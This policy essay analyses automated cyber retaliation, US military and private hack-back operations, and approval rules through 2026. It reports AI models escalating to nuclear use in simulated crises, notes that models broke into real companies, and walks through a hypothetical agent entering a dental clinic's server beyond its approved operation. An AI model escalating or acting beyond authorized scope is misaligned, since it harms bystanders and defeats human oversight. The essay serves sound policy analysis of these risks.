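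Getting rivals to believe the announcement is harder. A country can test a missile in public and still use the design afterward, but if it demonstrates how it would break into a rival's power grid, the rival repairs the flaw and the method stops working. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) examines 48 propositions about cyber conflict that other researchers had collected. Several describe this difficulty, including that capabilities are transitory and heavily classified, that signaling intent is problematic, and that the advantage comes from using a capability, not from possessing it. A country can still earn a general reputation through past operations. It could also threaten something crude that survives disclosure, such as flooding a server with junk traffic, but that would hardly scare a serious attacker.

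A state may also be able to deter attackers without automating retaliation. The political scientists Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott argue that much of the chance in nuclear brinkmanship comes from leaders themselves, who differ in how much risk they tolerate and how well they control their emotions. Neither side can be sure what the other's leader will do, so a threat can leave something to chance even when a human decides whether to retaliate.

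The most obvious difficulty is aiming the response. In 2001, Yurcik and Doss listed several problems with military hack-back, including identifying the attacker, getting clearance from the countries whose routers lie in between, and unanticipated technical effects. They also noted that an attacker may have nothing worth hitting. A group with a few thousand dollars' worth of computers can attack a country that depends on its networks, and would lose only those computers in a counterattack.

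The last condition receives less attention, but deterrence depends on it just as much. A threat deters only if attacking makes punishment more likely than staying quiet does. If A's software regularly hits B for attacks B didn't launch, B gains little by holding back and may decide to disable the software first. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* objects to nuclear brinkmanship on related grounds, since a threat that relies on chance leaves the outcome to chance. In cyberspace, how often A's software would hit B by mistake depends largely on false alarms.

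### One attack in 10,000 events

Suppose that MonsterMind's trigger fires on 99 percent of real attacks and on only 0.1 percent of everything else. That sounds excellent. But suppose also that only one event in 10,000 is an attack. In 10,000 events, the trigger then fires on average 0.99 times at the real attack and about ten times at the 9,999 harmless events. The share of its alarms that are real is

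0.99 / (0.99 + 9.999) ≈ 0.09

About ten of every eleven counterattacks therefore respond to an attack that never happened. At ten million events a day, the program would launch about 10,000 unprovoked counterattacks daily.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how rare attacks are. If one event in 100 were an attack, the same trigger would be right 91 percent of the time. Supporters of automatic retaliation could therefore reserve it for suspicious events, such as several power stations failing at once. But such events are so rare that engineers would have almost no real cases for measuring the trigger's error rates. Simulations are a poor substitute because, as Dotterrer and colleagues point out, defenders of real networks work with partial, noisy and often delayed information.

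Even when the software correctly detects an attack, it may strike back at the wrong computer. If it also traced real attacks to the correct computer four times out of five, only about 7 percent of its counterattacks would hit the right target.

A second check can help a great deal. If another test with the same error rates had to agree before the program struck back, about 99 percent of its counterattacks would respond to a real attack. But this works only if the two tests make their mistakes independently. An official who looks at the same alarm on the same screen hardly provides an independent check. Even if the official approved every response to a real attack and caught nine of every ten false alarms, only about half of the approved counterattacks would respond to a real attack, because so many of the alarms are false.

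People are most useful when they have information the sensors don't provide. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He depended on the faulty system for information about the missiles, but he had his own knowledge of how a war would probably begin.

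### When two systems answer each other

False alarms are more dangerous when the other side has also automated its retaliation. If each response is *k* times as strong as the attack it answers, the *n*th response is *kⁿ* times as strong as the first attack. When both systems use *k* = 1.5, the tenth response is about 58 times as strong as the first attack. When both use 0.8, it is about a tenth as strong, and the exchange dies out.

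If the two sides use different values, the exchange grows whenever their product is greater than one. If A answers at 1.5 and B at 0.6, the exchange still dies out, because the product is 0.9. But A can't tell whether its own value is safe unless it knows B's, which B will probably keep secret.

The biologist Michael Eisen described on a blog how something like this happened on Amazon in April 2011. Two booksellers used software to price a textbook on fly development. One program set its price at 0.9983 times its competitor's, and the other at about 1.27 times. Each rule made sense on its own, since the first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper and the second probably planned to buy the book from the first if anyone ordered it. But multiplying the two factors gives a number greater than one, so each round of repricing raised the price, which climbed to more than $23 million before it suddenly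 fell to about $100.

Cyberattacks would not grow so smoothly. Each side is ready to break into only a limited number of systems, so a real exchange would probably run out of targets before it reached 58 times the original force. But force is hard to measure, and a response its designers consider mild could hit something the other side considers vital. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* warns that a rival might mistake an operation that spread too far for an attack on its nuclear command system. One such mistake could do more harm than ten steps of steady growth.

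Requiring human approval slows an exchange of retaliation. Ten responses that take a second each would be over before the two governments could talk, whereas an hour's review of each one would give them ten hours. Just Security attributes the rarity of serious escalation in past cyber operations partly to the fact that human operators could pause, redirect or abort them.

The second change is that somebody can refuse. Suppose that officials on both sides turn down one response in three, and that a refusal ends the exchange. The chance of ten approvals in a row is then less than 2 percent. If only A requires approval, its officials make five of the ten decisions, and the chance is still only 13 percent. A state can therefore lower the risk by adopting the rule on its own. These figures assume that each decision is independent, but officials who have just approved two strikes may find it hard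 to refuse a third.

A pause doesn't make people moderate, either. In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill et al., 2003), pairs of volunteers took turns pressing on each other's fingers, with instructions to use exactly the force they had just felt. They thought they were matching it, but the force rose by an average of 38 percent each time. At that rate, ten responses would multiply the force by about 25. Governments may also retaliate more strongly than they intend if they notice the damage to their own hospitals more than the damage they cause abroad.

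### How a third country could start the fight

Suppose that country C wants A and B to fight. If both have automated their retaliation, C only has to attack A once in a way that A's software will blame on B. If *k* is 1.5, A and B will then keep escalating without further action by C. Even if *k* is 0.8, their responses will add up to four times the force of C's attack (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …).

C could also choose the victim. If it routed its attack through a hospital in B, A's software would disable the hospital and give B's government a reason to be furious. C could first send small attacks to learn which ones set off a response, because a fixed trigger always reacts to the same signal in the same way. A human official would be harder to manipulate this way, because they might notice that the third incident was suspiciously similar to the first two.

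Forged evidence is a real problem for automatic retaliation. Thinkst's *If the NSA has been hacking everything* (2015) describes leaked slides on "fourth-party collection", in which the NSA takes intelligence from other countries' spies or repurposes their hacking operations. An attack that uses one country's malware and typical methods may therefore be another country's work. In 2019, British and American agencies said that a Russian group, Turla, had used the tools and servers of Iranian hackers to spy on dozens of countries, so a response against those servers would have hit the Iranians.

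At the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, malware disabled the organizers' computers. Part of the code matched tools that North Korean hackers had used. About a month later, the security company Kaspersky showed that somebody had forged the match, and the United States has since charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Automatic retaliation based on that match would have struck North Korea.

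A defender can suspect the wrong party even when the attacker has forged nothing. In February 1998, intruders got into US military computers while the Pentagon was planning air strikes on Iraq, and officials suspected Baghdad. The intruders turned out to be two teenagers in California and a young hacker in Israel who had coached them. When the Pentagon later announced its counterattack plans, the analyst John Pike asked whether it would "start frying the home PCs of American teen-age hackers".

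Investigators took weeks to sort out the Olympic and Pentagon cases. In the Turla case, nearly two years passed between Britain's first public warning about the tools and the announcement that they were Iranian. A duty officer with two minutes to decide would probably have made the same mistake as the software. A pause therefore protects against provocation only if officials are allowed to extend it until they have evidence that the attacker couldn't have planted.

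### What AI models did in simulated crises

MonsterMind, if it existed, was probably a set of fixed rules. A government that built one in 2026 might well use an AI agent instead. In March the White House published a cyber strategy that promised to adopt such agents for "network defense and disruption", as Just Security reported. An agent chooses its own response, so nobody sets *k* in advance. Researchers have tested how language models behave in simulated international crises, which gives some idea of what an agent might choose.

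The best-known early experiment is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera and colleagues. Eight copies of the same model each ran a fictional country for 14 turns. Each turn, they could message one another and choose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. Each simulation started either in a calm world, after an invasion, or after a cyberattack. All five models tested escalated somewhat, often in unpredictable jumps, and tended to build up arms. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most erratic was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for a nuclear strike.

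Those models are several generations old, and their escalation depended partly on how the war game was set up. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter added two simple interventions to the same game that required no technical skill, and escalation fell substantially. That is encouraging for a careful user, but it also means that a careless instruction could increase escalation, as could an attacker who slips text into what the model reads.

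Another 2025 study, by Jensen and colleagues, tested seven models on 400 expert-written crisis scenarios. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama model recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also often recommended milder actions to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. If a defensive agent had the same bias, its *k* would change with the name of the country it was defending.

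In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play rival nuclear powers against each other in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave in, even when it was losing badly. The games included accidents that made an action more severe than the model had chosen. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in games without a time limit but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

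Payne found that when the models believed each other's threats, conflict sped up, and threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. This is his most awkward result for supporters of automatic retaliation, because Schelling's argument depends on opponents backing down from threats they believe, and the models usually didn't.

The experiments provide little evidence about whether an agent would pick the right target. The models read descriptions of a crisis and chose actions for a whole government. They didn't have to read network logs, trace an attack through hijacked routers or notice that someone had forged the evidence. They may also have behaved more recklessly because the war was obviously fictional. However, the models that broke into real companies in 2026 show that an agent can also treat a real system as fictional.

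The results matter for pre-authorization because an AI agent's *k* may change with the model, the wording of its instructions, the countries involved and the time left to decide. To measure *k*, a government would have to test its own agent on cyber incidents with forged evidence of their origin, offer it responses ranging from blocking an address to wiping a server, and let a second agent respond to its actions.

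## Defend forward: US operations in foreign networks since 2018

The US military has entered foreign networks to stop attacks for years, so far mostly using human operators. The doctrine behind these operations, public since 2018, is called "defend forward". The Pentagon's 2018 cyber strategy describes it as disrupting or halting malicious cyber activity at its source, even when that activity falls short of armed conflict. US Cyber Command, which runs military cyber operations, carries out the doctrine through "persistent engagement", in which its teams work against hostile hackers year-round, both directly and by helping other countries, instead of waiting for a major attack.

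### Why Cyber Command stopped waiting

Until 2018, Cyber Command kept much of its force ready for war. Meanwhile, hackers linked to China stole the records of more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office, North Korea wiped computers at Sony Pictures, and Russia interfered in the 2016 election. None of these operations clearly amounted to an armed attack, so the forces kept ready for war were little used.

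A defender who waits for attacks learns about new malware only after someone has used it, and blocking one attack leaves the hackers free to try another target. General Paul Nakasone, who led Cyber Command from 2018 to 2024, argued for operating in foreign networks by comparing it to naval defense: "Our naval forces do not defend by staying in port."

The comparison with naval patrols is incomplete because the high seas belong to nobody, while every server has an owner and is located in some country. Cyber Command therefore has to either get permission to enter foreign networks or enter without it.

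### Operations with and without an invitation

In a hunt-forward operation, another government invites an American team to look for intruders on its networks. The team installs detection equipment, searches alongside local staff and takes home what it learns about the malware. Ichida (2026), in *The Reality of Japan's Active Cyber Defense*, counts 40 such operations in 21 countries between 2018 and March 2023. The largest ran in Ukraine from December 2021 to March 2022. In another, a team found hostile activity in Lithuania's foreign and defense ministries. Ichida notes that the public statements on these two operations don't reveal whether the teams disrupted anything at its source.

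An invited search isn't an external response, because the owner has agreed to it. But Lithuania can consent only for its own ministries. If the trail leads to a rented server in another country, Lithuania's invitation doesn't cover that server.

The best-known uninvited operation took place during the US midterm elections of November 2018. The Washington Post later reported that Cyber Command had cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a company in St. Petersburg that had used fake American accounts to influence voters. The company was offline on election day and for a day or so afterwards. President Trump confirmed the operation in 2020.

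A Russian news site linked to the company reported that the attackers had damaged a server in its office and wiped others it rented in Sweden and Estonia. The site isn't a reliable source, but if its account is true, an operation against a Russian company also wiped servers in two friendly countries.

In 2020, Cyber Command disrupted TrickBot, a criminal botnet of at least a million hijacked computers whose owners had done nothing wrong. Officials feared that the botnet's operators might disrupt that year's election. Krebs on Security reported that someone had sent the infected machines a false setting that gave the command server's address as 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses for itself. The machines then tried to connect to themselves instead of the server. The Washington Post identified Cyber Command as the sender. The botnet soon recovered.

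Cyber Command's operation was technically very similar to the FBI's botnet removals. But the FBI asked a judge for permission, specified its commands and changed only machines in the United States, while Cyber Command acted under military authority against a botnet with victims in many countries.

### How approval moved down from the president

President Obama's directive of October 2012, which Snowden leaked the following year, drew nearly the same line as the strict rule. It treated defense of the government's own networks as routine and set special procedures for operations with effects outside them. The president had to approve any operation likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths, retaliation against the United States or serious damage to its foreign policy. The government also generally needed the consent of countries where it expected effects, though the president could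 make exceptions. In an emergency, the defense secretary could act before getting the president's approval.

The approval process was slow. In 2016 Cyber Command wanted to delete Islamic State propaganda from servers that might be in about 35 countries outside Iraq and Syria. Agencies argued for weeks about which governments to warn. They notified about 15, and Cyber Command acted in five or six. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, later wrote that approvals were "frozen solid" when he arrived, according to CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon*.

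In August 2018, Trump replaced the directive with NSPM-13, a classified memorandum that lets the president delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defense secretary for time-sensitive operations. Lawfare's *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations* explains that whoever receives the authority can also make coordination decisions that the National Security Council would otherwise make. In Breaking Defense's *Trump eases cyber ops but safeguards remain* (2018), a general on the Joint Staff said that "some things are always going to stay at the presidential level" but wouldn't say which. MeriTalk reported that members of Congress waited more than 17 months to read the memorandum.

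Congress loosened the rules in the same month through the annual defense act. One section lets the president or defense secretary authorize Cyber Command to act in foreign networks to disrupt an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of cyberattacks against the United States by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *Letter to Joseph R. Biden, President of the United States* describes Congress's intent as making the country "more agile and forward". Another section classed secret cyber operations as traditional military activity, so they don't need the presidential finding that covert action requires. Congress has since added Mexican criminal groups to the permitted targets.

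In June 2019, The New York Times reported that the United States had placed code inside Russia's power grid. Two officials believed that nobody had briefed President Trump on the operation in any detail, and the new law didn't require his approval. Trump called the story untrue. If the report was accurate, someone other than the president had approved an operation that Russia could have seen as preparation for war.

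The Biden administration tightened the process slightly in 2022, giving the State Department more ability to monitor operations and agencies a formal way to object. Gary Corn, formerly Cyber Command's top lawyer, warned against going further in CyberScoop's *State to gain more ability to monitor DOD cyber ops*. If the White House had to decide case by case, he said, "you're basically undermining the objective of delegation".

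Trump's second administration planned to re-examine NSPM-13, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*. In August 2026, the law firm Wiley's *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime* still described NSPM-13 as the model for reviewing such operations.

The White House's national strategy of March 2026, *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, is more aggressive in tone. It promises to use "the full suite" of defensive and offensive operations and to defeat adversaries "before they breach our networks and systems". It also calls for private companies to help disrupt hostile networks, which led to a separate program in August. The strategy doesn't discuss who must approve an operation or how to keep one from escalating. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Trump Administration's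 Cyber Strategy* (2026), found it unclear whether the administration would ask Congress for new authority.

### What "a human approved it" can mean

A spokesperson could truthfully say that a human had approved the operation in every row of this table.

| Who approves | What they approve | What they may leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| A judge, in the FBI's KV Botnet removal | Particular commands against one piece of malware, for 14 days | Which individual routers receive them |
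| The president, under the 2012 directive | An operation likely to have significant consequences | Technical steps and exact timing |
| The defense secretary, under the 2018 memorandum | Operations within the authority the president has delegated | Unknown, because the limits are classified |
| The president or defense secretary, under the 2018 law | Action against one state's continuing campaign | Possibly the targets, tools, dates and countries the operation passes through |

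The judge's approval meets the strict rule. Approval under the 2012 directive could meet it too, if it was equally specific. An official who approves only "action against Russia's election interference" has given pre-authorization, even if every later step is lawful.

This may have mattered less so far than it seems to, because many people work below the official who signs. Corn says that the Defense Department reviews every proposed operation for legality. Planners choose a target, lawyers question it, and an operator can stop if something unexpected turns up. Any of them can prevent a mistake that the campaign's approval would have allowed. If an AI agent took over the planners' and operators' work, the same approval would cover far more decisions that no person had made.

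### Do these operations cause escalation?

The political scientists Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, two of the main theorists of persistent engagement, think US operations in foreign networks mostly won't escalate to armed conflict. In *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, and Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics* (2019), they argue that states have tacitly agreed to compete in cyberspace below that level. States learn where the boundary lies from what their rivals do and tolerate. Constant contact should make the boundary clearer, so a state can compete harder without crossing it.

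Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, argues in *The Implications of Persistent (and Permanent) Engagement in Cyberspace* (2019) that US operations could either calm cyber conflict or intensify it. Rivals may hold back under American pressure, but they may also see the operations as aggression and hack more in return, which Cyber Command would then take as a reason to push harder. Iran offers some support for this worry. After Stuxnet damaged its enrichment plant, Iran built up its own hacking forces, and Iranian hackers flooded the websites of dozens of American financial institutions with junk traffic.

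The two sides disagree mainly about how a rival interprets an intrusion. Outsiders can rarely observe this, so researchers have instead tallied what happened after known attacks and asked people how they would react to hypothetical ones.

Counts of past cyber operations are reassuring. *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists* (Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness, 2014) examined 126 pairs of rival states from 2001 to 2011 and found cyber conflict in only 20. *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, 2019) examined 272 operations between rivals from 2000 to 2016 and concluded that cyber operations had generally not been escalatory. *Invisible Digital Front* (Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov, 2019) compared 1,841 cyberattacks during the war in Ukraine from 2014 to 2016 with the fighting on the ground and found little sign that the attacks affected it.

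In experiments reported in *Cyberterrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2022), Ryan Shandler and colleagues showed simulated news reports of terrorist attacks to 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Only lethal cyberattacks produced strong support for retaliation. Ministers may react differently from these members of the public because they receive intelligence briefings and hear from worried allies.

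*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues, used a war game in which 580 players managed a crisis between nuclear powers. Some teams had a way to hack the rival's nuclear command system, and some learned that their own system was vulnerable. Overconfidence was a greater danger than fear of being hacked, because teams with a cyber exploit were more inclined to attack the rival's nuclear forces. Fear didn't push players into using nuclear weapons first, but vulnerability did encourage some teams to delegate launch authority in advance or automate it.

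Even very damaging attacks have not led to war. NotPetya, malware that Russia aimed at Ukraine in 2017, spread around the world and forced the shipping company Maersk to rebuild about 45,000 computers. Bogaciov (2026), in *Going on the offensive*, puts the total cost at close to $10 billion. The United States and its allies responded by publicly blaming Russia, imposing sanctions and, later, bringing criminal charges. This is good evidence that cyberattacks do not automatically escalate.

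Cyber operations can sometimes replace a more violent response. Lohn cites Healey and Robert Jervis's description of them as a "pressure release valve". In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Trump called off an air strike, while Cyber Command attacked a database that Iran used to plan attacks on oil tankers. No open conflict followed. But Healey and Jervis warn that these operations become more dangerous during a serious crisis, when each side expects the other to strike.

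The datasets have an important weakness for judging defend forward, because the two counts of rivals end before that policy began. They cover years when American operations often needed White House approval. Valeriano and Jensen reached the opposite conclusion to Cyber Command's and argued for keeping that restraint. The counts also omit operations that stayed secret and any secret retaliation.

The public record since 2018 contains too few cases to show whether US operations in foreign networks deter retaliation or provoke it. Nakasone acknowledged strikes on ransomware groups in 2021 and offensive operations in support of Ukraine in 2022. Ichida cites a US intelligence official's view that Russia had not clearly retaliated, partly to avoid further escalation, and Ichida considers this a sign of deterrence. But Russia could equally have been busy with its war or have retaliated in ways nobody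 noticed.

The operations of 2026 cast further doubt on the idea of a tacit boundary. According to General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Cyber Command was already "disrupting and degrading and blinding" Iran before the first American bombs fell on February 28. The March strategy also claims credit for leaving adversaries "blind and uncomprehending" during the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In September, the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, Katie Sutton, described cyber as an integrated tool of warfare, Otto reported in *Pentagon cyber chief* (2026). She also presented it as an option below armed conflict that leaders can try first. A government that finds American code in its air defense network may not want to wait to learn whether the code is meant for war or for something short of it.

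### Does the record apply to machines?

The known US operations since 2018 are only weak evidence of how an automated agent would perform, because they are the ones that officials approved and operators carried through. No dataset includes the operations that lawyers rejected, or that operators abandoned, for example because a server turned out to belong to a hospital. An agent may choose to carry out the operations that people rejected or abandoned.

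The number of operations has also stayed small because people usually need time to gain access to a foreign network, study it and build a tool that works there. This delay gives others time to object. If agents do the same work in hours, a state can run many more operations, and risks too small to show up in the record start to matter.

If each operation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a serious conflict, 272 operations would start none about three times out of four. If agents ran 1,000 operations a year at the same risk, the chance of at least one serious conflict each year would be 63 percent. Real operations vary in risk and are not independent, so the calculation shows only that a few hundred operations without a serious conflict are weak evidence that thousands would be safe.

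A tacit boundary also depends on someone noticing when a rival changes what it will tolerate. Operators can learn of a change from a diplomat's remark or an unusual troop movement, but an agent will miss it unless somebody adds it to the agent's instructions. A fixed list of forbidden targets has the advantage that anger after an attack won't alter it. However, an agent may fail to recognize a forbidden target when it reaches one, as happened when models broke into real companies in 2026.

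### What the military wants from AI

Cyber Command created the post of chief AI officer in 2025. Its budget request for AI in cyber operations rose from $5 million for fiscal 2026 to $138 million for fiscal 2027, according to *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026). The budget documents say the command must respond to threats "faster than human operators alone can achieve".

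In June 2026, a presidential memorandum on AI in defense and intelligence replaced a more cautious one from the Biden years. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first. Sutton said in September that the Pentagon should become "an AI-first organization", but also warned of poisoned data and weakened guardrails.

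Cyber protection teams mainly defend the military's own networks, and Army Cyber Command has planned an entire team made up of AI agents, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). TechRadar's *US Army trains AI agents for cyber missions* reported in August that human commanders still decide which risks machines may handle. In October the command's leader, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said it was constantly refining human oversight of AI, according to *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026). An oversight rule that changes constantly may suit new technology, but another government can't rely on it.

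The same command is also planning agents for attack. For *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, Biddle (2026) obtained documents on ECHOTRIBBLE, a program that would build agents "designed to autonomously navigate infrastructures" and neutralize targets. The command told potential contractors that the program was "primarily focused" on offensive missions, and that neutralizing a threat could mean disabling it temporarily or deleting it from the target. David Krueger, a machine learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, called such a mandate incredibly dangerous. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't apply to these agents because it excludes cyberspace.

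*US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Army has since picked a bid, and quotes an expert's question about the agents: "The target may well be hit. But what path will it take?" A commander who approves an attack on a command server hasn't necessarily approved entry into the households' routers and the university network along the way. The commander could approve the route as well, but the agent would have to propose it first and wait for an answer at each unfamiliar machine. That would give up much of the autonomy the Army is asking for.

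## The US program of August 2026 and the hack-back debate

US law has long forbidden the victim of a hack to enter the hacker's server, a practice called hack-back, though it lets soldiers and FBI agents do so under some conditions. In August 2026 President Trump ordered the government to set up a program in which private companies would help it break into the systems of foreign criminals. The program meets some, but not all, of the objections critics had raised during years of debate over hack-back.

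### What the law forbids

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization and has no exception for victims. A bank that traces its stolen customer files to a rented server cannot legally log in to delete them, even if it has found the password.

The act exempts the lawfully authorized investigative, protective or intelligence activity of a law enforcement or intelligence agency. ComplexDiscovery's *A program not yet publicly operational* points out that the exemption doesn't mention companies that do such work for an agency, and that no court has decided whether it covers them.

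Members of Congress have tried to loosen the ban several times. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which was introduced in 2017 and 2019 but never passed, would have given victims a defense against criminal charges if they entered an attacker's computer to identify the attacker or interrupt the attack. They would have had to notify the FBI first, and other people could still have sued them. The bill did not allow victims to break into an innocent intermediary's computer. That limit was sensible, but it would have left victims little room because attackers often use third-party infrastructure.

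More recent bills would revive letters of marque, the government licenses that once let private ships attack enemy vessels and keep what they captured. The US Constitution still allows Congress to grant them. A House bill proposed such licenses in 2025. On July 15, 2026, Senator Mike Lee and Representative Tim Burchett introduced the Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act, which would let the president license private operators to act against foreign cyber threats. The operators would have to post a bond and log their actions. Congress has enacted none of these bills.

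The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington policy group, thinks such proposals often seem to have more support than they do, so there may be less demand for them than the number of bills suggests.

### Capacity and deterrence against mistakes

Supporters argue first that the government can't handle the volume of cybercrime. The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints of internet crime in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* describes these as consumer losses, but they include about $3 billion from email fraud against businesses. Technology companies could add a great deal of capacity. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that some run vast infrastructure and have intelligence capabilities close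 to a state's.

The other main argument is deterrence. Many gangs live in countries that won't extradite them, so an American indictment has little effect on them, but they at least have to spend time and money replacing any servers they lose. CSIS hopes that more operations against criminals would also impress hostile governments. In CyberScoop's *A bold new strategy or a dangerous precedent?*, Joshua Steinman, a White House cyber official in Trump's first term, said that Russia and China already use private hackers on a large scale and called the new program a step toward parity.

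The case for capacity is stronger than the case for deterrence. Cyber Command disrupted the TrickBot botnet in 2020, but it soon recovered, so a gang may accept such losses as a normal part of its business. More operations would increase the losses, but nobody knows how large they would have to be before a gang gave up.

Critics worry most about hitting the wrong target. Michael Garcia, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, told CyberScoop that pressure to identify attackers faster could lower the standard of proof, and that a company might attack a foreign government by accident. Even a company that identifies the right gang may harm bystanders whose computers the gang has hijacked.

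Retaliation is another concern. When the FBI disrupted a botnet used by the Chinese group Flax Typhoon, the hackers flooded the bureau's systems with junk traffic and stopped only when they learned whom they were attacking, according to Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack?* (2026). A private company can't count on the same restraint. CSIS reports that companies fear for their staff if they go after drug cartels, and the security researcher Jake Williams has warned that Americans who take part could be accused of being combatants when they travel abroad.

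Critics also fear that the state would lose control. A company acting on its own can't know whether an intelligence service is already watching the server it wants to wipe, or whether diplomats are negotiating with the country where the server is located. But companies can add capacity without acting on their own, by supplying people and tools while an official decides whether to use them.

Government control doesn't remove the other risks, however, and it adds one under international law. If a contractor acting on official instructions crashes a hospital's server abroad, the crash is legally an act of the United States.

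### The memorandum of August 12, 2026

The White House's cyber strategy of March 2026 called for private help. Cooper, Chertoff and Pillay (2026) wrote in *Trump Admin Cyber Strategy Centers Private Sector in Offensive Cyber Operations* that this call raised "old questions without offering many new answers". Soon afterwards the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, denied that the administration wanted companies to conduct offensive operations and said it only wanted them to tell the government about the threats they faced (CyberScoop, *Trump administration isn’t pushing companies to conduct cyber offense*).

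Five months later Trump signed a memorandum that goes much further. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) orders the National Coordination Center, which grew out of an executive order on immigration enforcement, to create a program for "Participating Companies". These are private US firms that the government has vetted and put under contract.

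The companies would take part in two kinds of operation against foreign criminal groups. A surveillance operation involves entering a computer without the owner's permission to collect information, and is meant to remain undetected. It may include manipulation or temporary disruption, as long as there is no intent to affect the system's usability. An effects operation involves manipulating, disrupting or destroying systems or the data on them. Both are external responses when carried out in reaction to an attack, even if the company only collects information.

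Two executive directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, oversee the program. They must review every proposed operation, called a package, and approve it in writing before the company may act. This requirement is closer to the strict rule than the 2018 law on military cyber operations is. The strict rule also requires each package to be specific, but the memorandum leaves that to procedures and templates the directors have not yet written.

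The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. The memorandum calls these "Critical Outcomes". This rule does not cover an operation with a one in ten chance of killing a patient, because that operation is not "likely" to kill anyone. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* adds that the memorandum does not explain how officials should assess lesser harms, such as outages at a cloud service that many customers share.

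No judge has to approve an operation against foreigners abroad. If an operation is directed at an American, or touches on the government's duties under the Constitution, federal law or international law, the Justice Department must make sure the operation has any authorization it needs, "judicial or otherwise". Garcia wanted courts to oversee the program, as they do when companies get court orders to take down criminal networks. Court oversight would also improve the public record, since much of what outsiders know about the FBI's botnet removals comes from affidavits that agents wrote for judges.

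The memorandum doesn't make clear who would do the hacking. It describes companies conducting operations, but its approval clause refers to operations conducted "by personnel of their respective departments". Companies might break into servers under government supervision, or they might only build tools and propose targets while federal employees carry out the operations. ComplexDiscovery notes that a company has much less legal exposure if it never enters a foreign system.

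### One operation, from proposal to halt

Suppose a ransomware gang locks the computers of a hospital chain in Ohio. The chain's security company belongs to the program and traces the gang's control panel to a rented server abroad. Suppose also that companies do carry out operations themselves, and that the chain's company uses an AI agent. The memorandum doesn't mention AI agents, so it neither permits nor forbids them.

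| Stage | What the memorandum requires | What an AI agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | The company may use threat information from clients and public agencies | Search the clients' data for traces of the gang |
| Proposal | The company submits a package on a standard template | Draft the package, including the evidence about who the target is |
| Review | Other agencies check for conflicts, and the directors approve in writing | Sort and summarize packages for the directors |
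| Surveillance | The company stays within the approved limits | Enter the server, look around and choose where to go next |
| Effects | The directors have approved this step too | Choose which programs to disable, and how |
| Halt | The company stops and notifies the center if it discovers that it has exceeded the limits | Notice the mistake and stop, or carry on |

On Monday the directors approve a surveillance operation. On Tuesday the agent enters the server and finds passwords for three more machines. If the package covers only the server at one address, the agent has to stop, and the company has to submit another package. But if it covers "infrastructure used by the gang", the agent decides for itself which machines those are.

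The agent enters all three. Two are the gang's backup servers, and the third, where the gang has been hiding stolen files, belongs to a dental clinic in Texas. The company must now stop the operation, limit what it does with any information about Americans, and notify the center, which notifies the Justice Department.

That duty begins only when the company discovers the mistake. AI agents in attacks have issued about 1,500 commands an hour. At that rate, an agent could issue 500 commands, some of them inside the clinic's server, if an employee took 20 minutes to notice. A company may also take far longer. Anthropic found out about its models' first break-in seven months after it happened.

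The examples in this clause all concern Americans or computers in the United States. If the clinic were in Portugal, the company would still have to stop under a package that excluded machines like the clinic's. But if the package covered all the gang's infrastructure, the company could argue that a hijacked server was part of it, and the clinic's protection would depend on the wording of a document it will never see.

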